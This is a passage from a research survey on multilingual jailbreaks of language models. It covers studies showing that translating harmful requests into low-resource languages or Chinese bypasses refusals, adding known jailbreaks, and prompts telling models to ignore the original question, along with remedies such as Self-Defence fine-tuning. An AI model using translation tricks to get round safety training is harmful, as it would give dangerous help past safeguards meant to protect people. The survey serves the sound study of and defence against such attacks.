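The Brown team counted a response as compliance if it contained even one usable step, so the label covers both thorough answers and very thin ones. In *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined one of the two compliant responses that the Brown team had printed, a Scots Gaelic one shown only in part. The group, based at the University of California, Berkeley, sent the same request to the same version of GPT-4 three times and read the full responses. All three began much like the printed one, but none contained anything a person could act on. An earlier version of GPT-4, from March 2023, gave similar results.

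The other printed example, in Zulu, names a type of software that is widely used and legal in most countries. The labellers marked 733 responses in the four languages as compliance, and two examples can't show that the rest were equally empty. But researchers tend to print their clearer cases, so it isn't reassuring that both are weak.

Souly and colleagues count the Brown study among those that treat any response short of an explicit refusal as a success. That is a little unfair, since the Brown labellers required a usable step and set vague responses aside as unclear. Their objection to yes-or-no labels has more force. They propose a graded score instead:

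$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A judge model rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each rescaled to 0–1. A response scores zero if it refuses or if it contains nothing specific or convincing. Under the Brown rules, a response with one weak suggestion counts the same as a complete set of instructions.

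The Berkeley group also suspected that the tricks that stop a model from refusing make it worse at answering. They tested 37 jailbreak methods, including translation into the same four low-resource languages. To separate willingness from ability, they applied the methods to Dolphin, an open model whose developers had trained out its safety behaviour. Dolphin answers harmful requests anyway, so any drop in quality must come from the method. The methods that were best at stopping ordinary models from refusing tended to get the worst answers from Dolphin. The pattern was the same when they applied the methods to harmless exam questions and gave those to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. This tendency covers all 37 methods and doesn't isolate the effect of translation, but it fits the results in Hmong and Guarani, where GPT-4 rarely refused but usually gave no useful answer.

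They also criticized the requests. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 ask for essentially the same thing, and the group kept only 25 of the 520 for its own test set after removing duplicates, vague items and requests that current models readily answer. The repetition makes the rates slightly less precise than they would be with 520 separate requests. The inclusion of requests that models readily answer matters less here than it might elsewhere, because GPT-4 refused 99% of the list in English.

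The Brown rates are a valid measure of how often GPT-4 failed to refuse, but they are better read as an upper limit on how much real help it gave. Nobody knows how far below that limit the true figure was.

### Why the authors call it everyone's problem

Until then, poor performance in languages with little text had mainly hurt their speakers, who got worse translations, search results and chatbots. Yong and colleagues argue that weak refusals are different, because anyone with access to the model can use free translation to write a request in a language such as Zulu and read the reply. Tests for toxicity and bias exist mostly for languages such as English, Arabic, Italian and Chinese, and measuring progress only in English creates what Yong calls an "illusion of safety".

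The argument concerns two groups of people. The first is speakers of low-resource languages, who use these models with weaker protection. The team's rough count is nearly 1.2 billion, though the speakers in the three lowest classes of the Joshi table add up to about 2.3 billion. The second is people with bad intentions who speak English or another well-served language. The combined 79% describes what a determined member of the second group could achieve. For a Zulu speaker, the relevant figure is the Zulu rate, which is only approximate because the requests were machine translations and not what a Zulu speaker would write. Machine translation makes the test realistic for malicious English speakers, who would use the same tool.

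The general risk in 2023 depended on how useful the replies were after two passes through a translator, and the Berkeley results suggest that many weren't useful. The risk could grow over time, since a model with better Hmong could turn some of its unclear responses into harmful ones. But developers can also use cheap translation to put an incoming request into English and check it before the model responds.

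Preventing misuse can also conflict with serving people who speak these languages. A developer worried only about misuse could have the model decline to respond in any language where its safety training is weak. That would close the gap, and a model that always said it didn't understand Zulu would have no failures under the Brown labelling rules, but Zulu speakers couldn't use it in their own language. Yong and colleagues clearly don't want this. They point out that companies already use GPT-4 for translation, language teaching and the preservation of small languages, and they ask developers to build safeguards for many languages and to publish safety tests beyond English. Adding languages to safety training may have drawbacks, though. Tech.co quotes Yong as saying that in other recent work it made a model safer in the added languages but worse at tasks unrelated to safety.

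### Disclosure and limits

The team reported its findings to OpenAI. According to Tech.co, OpenAI acknowledged the research and agreed to consider it, but did not say how or when. The paper appeared in December 2023 at a workshop on socially responsible language modelling at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

The study tested one version of one model, so it can't show whether the gap was peculiar to OpenAI's training or common to the models of the time. XSafety's results for four other models, from the same month, make a common problem more likely. The use of machine translation is a more serious limitation, because translation was probably worst in the same four languages where GPT-4 often failed to refuse. A bad translation can add to the unclear responses, but it can also obscure a request just enough that the model gives a vague, on-topic reply, which the labellers might then mark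 as compliance. Errors in translating the replies back into English add to the uncertainty.

One could estimate the size of this effect by translating each request into Zulu and back, then sending GPT-4 the resulting English. If GPT-4 still refused 99% of the time, garbled translation could not explain much of the Zulu rate.

The study also does not establish the cause. Yong and colleagues attribute the weakness to the shortage of safety training data in these languages, an example of the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues had described. The order of the language groups fits that explanation. But OpenAI had not published GPT-4's pretraining data or its later training data, so the team could not compare how much safety data each language received. The team also could not examine the model's activations to see whether GPT-4 failed to detect the harm in a Zulu request or detected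 it and answered anyway.

Researchers can no longer repeat the test on the original system through OpenAI's standard service. The company's *Deprecations* page set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the June 2023 version, and by November OpenAI no longer listed it among the models awaiting retirement. The March 2023 version had already been retired in March 2026. A replication would have to use a newer model, and lower rates could mean either that the original figures were too high or that models had improved.

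## MultiJail, a test translated by native speakers

The third multilingual test of October 2023, MultiJail, used human translators instead of Google Translate. Deng and three colleagues worked at DAMO Academy (the Chinese company Alibaba's research institute) and Nanyang Technological University, both in Singapore, and at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. They treated ordinary users' exposure to harmful answers and deliberate misuse as separate problems. They also tried a remedy, Self-Defence, in which a model writes its own safety training examples in many languages. They presented the work in 2024 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference.

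### Fifteen requests in thirty languages

In a pilot, the team used Google Translate to translate 15 harmful requests from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, all written to get past a model's safeguards, into 30 languages. Ten of the languages were high-resource, ten medium and ten low, based on their share of Common Crawl. The team sent the 450 translations to ChatGPT (the June 2023 version), and people labelled English translations of the responses. The average share of unsafe responses rose from about 11% in the high-resource languages to about 55% in the low-resource ones.

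A difference that wide is probably real, but the rates themselves mean little. Each group's rate came from 150 responses to the same 15 requests, so a single request that got through in all ten languages would add nearly seven points. The main study found much lower rates, including 15% for ChatGPT in low-resource languages. It used different requests and only three low-resource languages, while the pilot had also included Burmese, Telugu, Gujarati and others.

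### The 315 requests

For the main set, the team added 300 requests from a public Anthropic collection of conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave. They picked conversations that Anthropic's scores and tags marked as harmful, left out general questions and answers, and kept only the first sentence of each conversation. Native speakers translated all 315 requests into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Other native speakers then checked a random sample, and the team aimed for a pass rate above 97%.

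MultiJail's prompts all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. XSafety's builders had avoided test material from these companies in case developers had trained on it. If OpenAI had trained ChatGPT and GPT-4 to refuse some of these requests in English, the measured rate of unsafe answers in English would be too low, and the gap between English and other languages would look too wide. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it did.

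The translations also turned out to contain errors. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, a Stanford study that re-ran MultiJail on newer models, native speakers rated all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. They found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with notable problems, about 11% in all. Six were severe mistranslations, some of which changed the act the request was about. The raters may have been stricter than the original checkers. Across the three languages, translation quality had almost no relationship to how safely models responded (rank correlation of 0.05), so the errors probably distort the results for particular requests more than the averages.

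The Stanford group also had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful the requests were. It rated 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless, including one about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A helpful answer to a request like that is safe, so including these items lowers the unsafe rate. If none of the 45 could draw an unsafe response, excluding them would raise the unsafe rate by about a sixth in every language and leave the ratios between languages unchanged.

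### Ordinary users and deliberate misuse

In the first scenario, which Deng and colleagues call unintentional, someone writes a harmful request in their own language without trying to get around the model's safeguards, which are weaker than they would be in English. To simulate this, the team sent the models the translated requests with nothing added.

The requests called "unintentional" are still harmful, and most came from people who were trying to provoke a chatbot. In the test, such requests were about three times as likely to get an unsafe response in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. The paper concludes that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to come across harmful content by accident. That would also depend on how often ordinary speakers of a language like Bengali send such requests, and MultiJail has no data on this.

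In the second scenario, intentional, a person intends to misuse the model and adds a known jailbreak to the request. Language then mattered much less, and the unsafe rates no longer rose steadily for languages with less available text. The team hypothesizes that the jailbreak dominates the model's decision, so the choice of language has little effect.

### Results for ordinary requests

The team tested the June 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and had GPT-4 label the responses. The figures are percentages of all responses.

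| Language | ChatGPT, unsafe | ChatGPT, invalid | GPT-4, unsafe | GPT-4, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Chinese | 2.22 | 0.00 | 3.49 | 0.00 |
| Italian | 2.86 | 0.32 | 2.54 | 0.32 |
| Vietnamese | 7.94 | 1.27 | 4.76 | 0.95 |
| **High-resource average** | 4.34 | 0.53 | 3.60 | 0.42 |
| Arabic | 6.03 | 0.32 | 3.49 | 1.27 |
| Korean | 9.84 | 1.59 | 3.81 | 0.63 |
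| Thai | 18.10 | 2.54 | 5.08 | 0.95 |
| **Medium-resource average** | 11.32 | 1.48 | 4.13 | 0.95 |
| Bengali | 28.25 | 8.25 | 12.70 | 4.13 |
| Swahili | 7.94 | 0.32 | 6.35 | 1.59 |
| Javanese | 8.57 | 11.43 | 11.43 | 13.33 |
| **Low-resource average** | 14.92 | 6.67 | 10.16 | 6.35 |

In English, ChatGPT gave two unsafe responses and GPT-4 gave three. Both models gave more in each of the nine other languages, and the average for low-resource languages was 3.4 times the average for high-resource languages with ChatGPT and 2.8 times with GPT-4.

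The steady rise in ChatGPT's unsafe response rate from high- to medium- to low-resource languages depends on Bengali. Without it, the low-resource average would be 8.3%, below the medium-resource average of 11.3%. ChatGPT gave unsafe responses in Swahili no more often than in Vietnamese, and much less often than in Thai. With 315 requests per language, a rate of 8% can vary by chance by about three points either way. The order of Swahili, Javanese and Korean is therefore uncertain, but the rates for Bengali and Thai are clearly higher.

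GPT-4 showed a different pattern. Its high- and medium-resource averages were nearly the same, at 34 and 39 unsafe responses out of 945, but its rate more than doubled in the low-resource group. That increase didn't depend on Bengali, since Swahili and Javanese alone averaged 8.9%. GPT-4's advantage over ChatGPT was large in Thai, Korean and Bengali but small or absent in most of the high-resource languages. In Javanese, GPT-4 had the higher unsafe rate, though by only nine responses.

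Leaving out the invalid responses changes little, unlike in the Brown study. ChatGPT's Bengali rate rises from 28% to 31%, and GPT-4's Javanese rate from 11% to 13%. Both models evidently handled these languages well enough to answer most requests, so the rates reflect missing refusals more than garbled text.

### How well the pattern holds up

The team repeated the ChatGPT test three times with some randomness in its choice of words, using a different random seed each time. The average unsafe rate outside English rose from 10.19% to 11.44%, and the three groups of languages stayed in the same order. Replacing the human translations with Google's also raised the average only slightly, from 10.19% to 11.15%. Machine translation therefore made little difference in these nine languages, which is relevant to the worry that Brown's machine translations had garbled its requests. Google Translate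 may well be worse in Hmong or Guarani than in Korean, though.

The Brown group had tested the same version of GPT-4 in five of MultiJail's languages, using different requests and human labellers. Both studies found unsafe rates of about 13% in Bengali and 3% in Arabic. In Thai, the Brown group found a rate of 10%, compared with 5% in MultiJail. GPT-4 graded its own responses in MultiJail, so it is somewhat reassuring that MultiJail's figures are mostly close to those based on human labels.

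Deng and colleagues also found that 44.76% of requests drew an unsafe response from ChatGPT in at least one language, and 27.30% did from GPT-4. If failures in different languages were independent, the rates in the table would give about 63% and 43%. So the same requests tended to fail in several languages, much more than in the Brown study, where the observed rate was close to the one expected under independence. Some of these may be borderline requests that the models handle unreliably in any language but English.

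The team also tested three open models, Vicuna, Llama 2 Chat and SeaLLM-v2. Llama 2 Chat had the lowest average unsafe rate outside English, 2.82%, but 22% of its responses were invalid, and it mostly answered in English whatever the language of the request. SeaLLM-v2, a model for Southeast Asian languages that three of the four MultiJail authors helped to build, had unsafe rates of 2.86% in Vietnamese, 4.44% in Thai and 6.03% in Javanese, lower than those of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In Bengali and Swahili, which its developers had not focused on, 26% and 30% of its responses were unsafe, and about 60% were invalid.

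The team credits SeaLLM's extra training in Southeast Asian languages. That training improved both the model's command of the languages and its safety, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

### Self-Defence

Self-Defence avoids most of the cost of human-written safety data by having the model produce it, and it works as follows.

1. The researchers write a few example pairs in English, each with a request and a good response. Some of the requests are unsafe, and the response explains why the model won't help. Others are general requests with ordinary helpful responses, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.
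2. The model writes more English pairs of both kinds, using these as a guide.
3. The model translates all the pairs into each target language.
4. The researchers combine the English pairs and the translations into one training set.
5. They fine-tune the same model on that set.

For the main experiment, the team used 50 English pairs, 15 unsafe and 35 general. Translations into nine languages brought the total to 500. The team then fine-tuned ChatGPT on all the pairs through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with three passes over the data. In the unintentional scenario, its average unsafe rate outside English fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. In the intentional scenario, the rate fell by 20.92 percentage points, but most responses remained unsafe.

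Surprisingly, 15 refusals per language removed about three fifths of the unsafe responses to ordinary requests. ChatGPT had probably already learned to refuse, and the examples only extended that behavior to languages such as Bengali and Thai. The experiment did not test this explanation. It also covered only languages in the training set, so it can't show whether the effect would extend to others, such as Burmese.

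### The cost in usefulness

The team then varied the share of unsafe pairs in the training set. They measured usefulness as the average accuracy on two standard tests, with 180 questions from each. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. X-CSQA has multiple-choice common-sense questions. All figures are percentages. The safety column covers the unintentional scenario, on a sample of 30 requests per language.

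| Unsafe pairs in the training set | Safe responses | XNLI | X-CSQA | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.33 | 40.00 | 53.33 | 46.67 |
| 30 | 93.00 | 40.00 | 42.78 | 41.39 |
| 70 | 95.33 | 31.67 | 50.00 | 40.83 |
| 100 | 97.67 | 23.33 | 47.22 | 35.28 |

Most of the safety gain came with the first 30%, the share used in the main experiment. Usefulness fell by about 5 points at that stage and by 11 in total. With so few questions, chance can move a single test score by about seven points, which probably explains why X-CSQA drops and then recovers. The fall in XNLI is too large to explain by chance. Guessing would score 33%, so a model at 23% was probably refusing some questions or answering them in the wrong form, which is a different problem from reasoning less well.

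The table also has no row for ChatGPT before any fine-tuning. The top row is a model fine-tuned only on general pairs, so it is unknown how much Self-Defence degrades the original ChatGPT in total.

Deng and colleagues suspected that the model's refusals explained too little. Most declined with only a short reason, and the team suggested that fuller explanations might preserve usefulness. A later experiment casts some doubt on this. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small open models on responses that OpenAI's o1-mini had given to XSafety's requests. The unsafe rate on MultiJail rose in all three. The worst case was Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, where it rose from 5.0% to 21.6%. The rise in Llama 3 could have been due to chance.

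The researchers then removed o1-mini's nuanced responses, about a third of the data, and kept only simple refusals. The unsafe rate fell below its starting point in Llama 3 (from 12.5% to 5.9%) and Qwen3 (from 5.7% to 4.0%) but remained above it in Gemma. Many of the nuanced responses were careful answers to sensitive questions, not the detailed refusals that Deng and colleagues had in mind, so this isn't a direct test of their idea. It does suggest that short refusals are safer to train on than Deng and colleagues assumed. Scores on school mathematics fell by roughly four to nine points in all three models with either kind of data.

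### Why the gain may not carry over to other models

Self-Defence requires a model to write decent training examples and translate them into languages in which its own safety is weak. ChatGPT could do this in the nine languages of the test, where fewer than 3% of its responses were invalid. Llama 2 Chat gave invalid responses to about 40% of the Bengali and Swahili requests, and would probably write poor training data in both languages. ChatGPT also refused nearly every test request in English, so it had strong safety behaviour to extend to other languages, while Vicuna, which had no specific safety tuning, had little.

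Similar training has had less predictable effects on small open models. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, fine-tuned three models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on 700 pairs, 100 each in English and six other languages, about the scale of Self-Defence. They tested the models on MultiJail and counted invalid responses as failures. The average failure rate of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 32% to 22%, but its rate in Swahili went from 38% to 39%. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 started at 11% and barely changed.

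Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, used many more training examples, with safe responses from GPT-4o in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, failures on MultiJail fell from 21% to 8%. Its score on a multilingual general knowledge test also fell, from 48% to 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In Qwen3, the failure rate fell overall but rose from 20% to 36% in Javanese, which was not in the training data.

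Their training set had none of the general examples that Self-Defence mixes in, which may explain much of the collapse in Llama 3. Model size may matter too. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that refusal training reduced general knowledge and fluency only slightly in their larger model, but more in their smaller one.

Qin and colleagues also count invalid responses as failures, which makes some MultiJail results look far worse than others. They report a 95% failure rate for Qwen3 in Swahili before any training. Zhang and colleagues found that 87% of the same model's Swahili responses were invalid, so most of those failures were nonsense rather than harmful help.

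None of these experiments ran Self-Defence itself. All three trained models on examples those models had not written, whereas ChatGPT learned from its own text, which may have disturbed its other abilities less. (Qin and colleagues include a method called Self-Defense in their comparisons, but it is an unrelated technique in which a model checks its own responses.) It is therefore still unclear how much of ChatGPT's improvement came from the method and how much from ChatGPT itself.

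Later work still uses machine-written safety data but checks it more. Neuwinger and colleagues had one model write harmful requests in 44 languages, along with harmless requests of the same form to discourage needless refusals. A different model checked the requests, and native or fluent speakers with safety expertise then reviewed a sample. The reviewers agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. They often rejected a harmless label because the softened request still seemed harmful to them.

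## How much weaker refusal is in Chinese

XSafety, the Brown study, MultiJail and three later studies all tested Chinese, the only language besides English that they have in common. In *The Language Barrier* (2024), Shen, Tan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University gave GPT-4 machine translations of requests from AdvBench, the list the Brown team had used. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues at LMU Munich sent 572 machine-translated requests to small open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. Zhao and colleagues at Harbin Institute of Technology tested the same three models on MultiJail and AdvBench before retraining them.

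The table gives unsafe rates in percent and gaps in percentage points. The groups did not all count unsafe answers the same way. The Harbin group counted irrelevant answers as unsafe, the Johns Hopkins group left them out, and the Munich group used a classifier to decide whether the model complied.

| Test | Model | Chinese | English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSafety | ChatGPT | 8.1 | 1.0 | 7.1 |
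| XSafety | PaLM 2 | 21.6 | 10.3 | 11.3 |
| XSafety | Llama 2 Chat | 26.5 | 14.6 | 11.9 |
| XSafety | Vicuna | 10.6 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Brown | GPT-4 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| MultiJail | ChatGPT | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| MultiJail | GPT-4 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| MultiJail | Llama 2 Chat | 2.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| MultiJail | SeaLLM-v2 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| MultiJail | Vicuna | 15.2 | 57.1 | −41.9 |
| Johns Hopkins | GPT-4 | 0 | – | – |
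| Munich | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.9 | 1.9 | 10.0 |
| Munich | Gemma 2 9B | 3.1 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Munich | Qwen2.5 7B | 14.9 | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| Harbin, MultiJail | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3 | 14.6 | 5.7 |
| Harbin, MultiJail | Gemma 2 9B | 9.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| Harbin, MultiJail | Qwen2.5 7B | 10.2 | 12.7 | −2.5 |
| Harbin, AdvBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 12.5 | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| Harbin, AdvBench | Gemma 2 9B | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
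| Harbin, AdvBench | Qwen2.5 7B | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

In 17 of the 19 comparisons, the model did worse in Chinese. GPT-4 complied with 14 of the Brown team's 520 requests in Chinese and 5 in English, and with 11 of MultiJail's 315 in Chinese and 3 in English. Either difference alone could be luck, but the combined totals are 25 and 8 out of 835, a gap that chance would rarely produce. GPT-4 was about three times as likely to comply in Chinese, but it still refused about 97% of the Chinese requests.

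The 0% rate that Shen and colleagues at Johns Hopkins found is a little surprising, since the Brown team found 2.7% with requests from the same list. The labelling may account for much of the difference, because Shen and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the responses, while the Brown team used people who counted a single usable step as compliance. Shen and colleagues also used a different translation system, and they gave no English rate for GPT-4 alongside the Chinese one.

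Most of these rates may understate what users see, because the groups turned off the randomness in the model's output. When Deng and colleagues allowed some randomness, ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 4.0% in Chinese and stayed below 1% in English.

The gap is often wider for small open models. It is widest and most consistent for Llama 3.1 8B, at 6 to 11 points on all three tests. Size doesn't fully explain this, because Gemma 2 is about as small and its gap is under 3 points on two of the tests.

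On XSafety, ChatGPT was safer in Chinese than in any other non-English language, narrowly ahead of Spanish and Arabic. Most XSafety prompts started out in Chinese, which could have favoured it, but Chinese also came first among the nine translated languages of MultiJail, whose prompts started out in English.

ChatGPT's good results in Chinese don't extend to other models. In the Munich test, Llama 3.1 complied more often in Chinese than in Thai (10.0%), Polish (9.1%) or Arabic (6.1%). More Chinese text in pretraining doesn't reliably help either. *All Languages Matter* roughly estimates that Chinese made up 3.45% of PaLM 2's pretraining text, about 35 times its share of GPT-3's. Yet PaLM 2 had a higher unsafe rate in Chinese than ChatGPT, and a wider gap between Chinese and English.

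### The choice of test changes the gap

ChatGPT's gap between English and Chinese is 1.6 points on MultiJail and 7.1 on XSafety. Llama 2 Chat's is 2.2 on MultiJail and 11.9 on XSafety. The most likely reason the gaps are larger on XSafety is that it covers more kinds of prompts. MultiJail's items come from collections of harmful requests, while XSafety also includes insults, questions of ethics, and prompts that tell the model to ignore the original question and output a given text.

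A model may have learned to refuse obvious crimes in any language it reads well but still handle these less obvious cases properly only in English. The XSafety team reported that ChatGPT was much safer in English than in every other language when a prompt told it to ignore the original question. On insults, ethics and crime, ChatGPT's unsafe rate in Chinese was 15.2%, nearly twice its rate over the whole test. The team did not publish the matching English rate, so this shows that the mix of items matters but not how much wider the gap with English is.

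In the human re-count of XSafety, which included such prompts, 40.3% of Llama 2 Chat's responses were unsafe in Chinese, compared with 16.0% in English. ChatGPT's rates were 5.8% in Chinese and 2.3% in English.

Vicuna is the strangest case in the table because it was far less safe in English than in Chinese on MultiJail. Garbled text explains this gap in Bengali but not in Chinese, where under 2% of responses were invalid. Deng and colleagues attribute Vicuna's erratic results to its training data, which consisted of users' conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4 in a disorganised mix of languages. Vicuna also had little refusal training in English that could carry over to Chinese.

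Adding a known jailbreak raised the unsafe rates on MultiJail in both languages, to 41.9% in Chinese and 28.3% in English for GPT-4, and to 81.3% and 72.1% for ChatGPT. For GPT-4, the gap between the two languages grew from 2.5 points to almost 14, but the ratio of the Chinese rate to the English rate fell from about 3.7 to 1.5. *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2025) reports that adversarial prompts worked more often in Chinese than in English on every model tested, including GPT-4o and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max.

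### Models built in China

If safety training is weak outside English because most of its examples are in English, a model whose developers worked heavily in Chinese might show a smaller gap, or even be weaker in English. The evidence for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 is mixed. In the Harbin tests, it did about equally well in both languages. On MultiJail it failed on 32 requests in Chinese and 40 in English, a difference that could easily be chance, and on AdvBench it failed on 7 in Chinese and 6 in English. Llama 3.1 had a clear gap between the languages on both benchmarks.

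Zhao and colleagues also used a measure that needs no judge. They took 100 harmful requests, each with a safe response $y_s$ and an unsafe one $y_u$, and calculated how probable the model found each response, averaged over its length:

$$\text{reward gap} = \frac{\log p(y_s \mid x)}{|y_s|} - \frac{\log p(y_u \mid x)}{|y_u|}$$

Here $x$ is the request and $|y|$ is the number of word pieces in a response. A larger value means a stronger preference for the safe response. Llama 3.1 scored 1.58 in English and 0.36 in Chinese, Gemma 2 scored 2.32 and 0.69, and Qwen2.5 scored 1.87 and 1.81. For Llama 3.1, a typical word piece of the safe response was about five times as probable as one of the unsafe response in English, but only 1.4 times as probable in Chinese. For Qwen2.5, the ratio was above six in both languages.

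The Munich result conflicts with this. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 complied with 14.9% of the requests in Chinese and 9.6% in English, a difference too large to be chance. It also complied more often in Chinese than in Spanish, Italian or Russian. Some of the Munich requests came from AdvBench, on which the Harbin group measured an English compliance rate of only 1.2%. The two groups evidently classified responses differently, and their English rates differ by more than the Munich rates for Chinese and English do. The safest reading is that Qwen2.5's compliance rates in Chinese and English are close, and that which one is higher depends on the method.

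DeepSeek's models give the clearest sign of a reverse gap. Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, wrote 3,100 test items based on a Chinese standard for generative AI services and prepared them in Chinese and English. Two judge models labelled the responses, and people checked a sample. The group scored four of the standard's five categories, because the fifth needed expert knowledge to judge. Averaged over those four, the unsafe rates in percent were:

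| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.3 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 62.2 |

Ying and colleagues report that English was worse than Chinese in every category, by an average of 21.7 points. Nearly all of that gap comes from R1. V3's gap is under 4 points, and in one category V3 did slightly worse in Chinese. The group suspects that R1, a reasoning model, is at greater risk because its chain of thought is exposed. That may explain why R1 is less safe than V3 in both languages, but not why R1 is so much worse in English.

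One plausible explanation is that DeepSeek did more of its safety work in Chinese, the language of the rules it has to follow at home. Confirming this would require DeepSeek's training data. The test also leans towards Chinese concerns. One category, violations of "core socialist values", covers incitement to violence but also political offences such as subverting the regime, which a developer training a model in English might never have thought to cover. But R1 was also far worse in English in the other three categories.

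Adding jailbreaks nearly eliminated the gap between languages. R1's unsafe rates were typically 80–90% in Chinese and 85–95% in English, and V3 reached 95–100% in many categories. *The Tower of Babel Revisited* found R1 less safe in Chinese under a different set of adversarial prompts, so the reverse gap seems limited to plain requests, or perhaps to this test.

Ying and colleagues also tested five other Chinese models and compared them with DeepSeek's results in Chinese. Average unsafe rates ranged from 3.6% for Alibaba's Qwen-Max to 26.6% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model also from Alibaba, so being built in China doesn't guarantee safe behaviour in Chinese. Moonshot, from the company that makes Kimi, averaged about 6%. None of these five has an English figure for comparison. Neither do the DeepSeek results in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), which used a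 Chinese-only test because most earlier work on DeepSeek had been in English.

The bilingual evidence on Kimi concerns political censorship, which is different from refusing harmful requests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* reports that Kimi switched to Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. The effect extended beyond questions about China and varied with the language of the question.

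If Moonshot trained Kimi to avoid certain subjects in Chinese, the avoidance mostly didn't carry over to other languages, much as refusals trained in English only partly carry over to Bengali. But Moonshot may have wanted Kimi to avoid those subjects only in Chinese, in which case this isn't a failure of cross-lingual generalization.

### Harms that a translated test leaves out

XSafety can't show whether a model recognises a harm that exists mainly in one place, because its builders removed the prompts tied to China. Hsu, Chen and colleagues at MediaTek Research and National Taiwan University built a test for that purpose in *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026). It has 400 prompts in Taiwanese Mandarin, half of them harmful. The harmful prompts cover scams, unlawful financial advice, medical misinformation, gender discrimination, hatred of ethnic and social groups, and political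 manipulation.

The harmless half consists of examples that resemble the harmful ones. A genuine shopping notice, for example, is paired with a fraudulent one that uses much the same vocabulary. A model will therefore do badly if it reacts to alarming words or treats anything written in the tone of customer service as safe.

The test is for detectors, which read a prompt and decide whether it is harmful, and not for chatbots that might refuse. Hsu and colleagues compared IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, a general-purpose detector, with their own Breeze Guard. Both have 8 billion parameters. The score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful) and recall $R$ (the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags):

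$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect detector scores 1. Breeze Guard can write out its reasoning first or answer directly, so it has two columns.

| Area | Granite Guardian | Breeze Guard, reasoning | Breeze Guard, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Unlawful financial advice | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Medical misinformation | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gender discrimination | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
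| Group hatred | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Political manipulation | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Overall | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Granite Guardian's F1 of 0.18 on scams means that it caught only about one in ten, assuming it raised few false alarms. It scored perfectly on political manipulation, although Hsu and colleagues had expected foreign models to miss Taiwan's political insults. Hostility probably shows in the tone even when the slang is unfamiliar, whereas a fraudulent delivery notice looks genuine to a reader who doesn't know how the local scams work.

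The comparison favours Breeze Guard in some ways. The same group defined the six areas, wrote the test and trained Breeze Guard on more than 12,000 prompts covering those areas, most of them written by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The scam prompts are scam messages, not requests for help with a scam, so a general-purpose detector may not classify them as harmful. Each area has only about 33 harmful prompts, so the smaller differences mean little, but those for scams and financial advice are too large to dismiss.

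Hsu and colleagues argue that a detector needs local knowledge from pretraining, and that later training on safety examples can't supply it. They built Breeze Guard on Breeze 2, a version of Llama 3 with further pretraining on text in traditional Chinese characters. Before any safety training, Breeze 2 recognised an ethnic stereotype and a slur that IBM's general model missed. Two examples are weak evidence, and a better test would be to train IBM's model on the same 12,000 prompts as Breeze Guard and see how much of the gap remained.

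Specialising also came with lower scores in English. On ToxicChat, a set of real English prompts to a chatbot, Breeze Guard scored at most 0.49, against 0.65 for Granite Guardian. On a second English test, Breeze Guard scored 0.83 and Granite Guardian 0.87.

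## Whether safety training in the weaker languages closes the gap

If refusals weaken in a language because safety training rarely covered it, the natural remedy is to add training examples in that language. Deng and colleagues tried this on ChatGPT with a method called Self-Defence, which cut the unsafe rate outside English from about 10% to 4%. In January 2024 Shen and colleagues had much less success with a small model and languages that have far less text online. Later methods have narrowed the gap a good deal, but mostly in languages that the model already handled fairly well. Their developers have rarely measured how many harmless requests the retrained models refuse.

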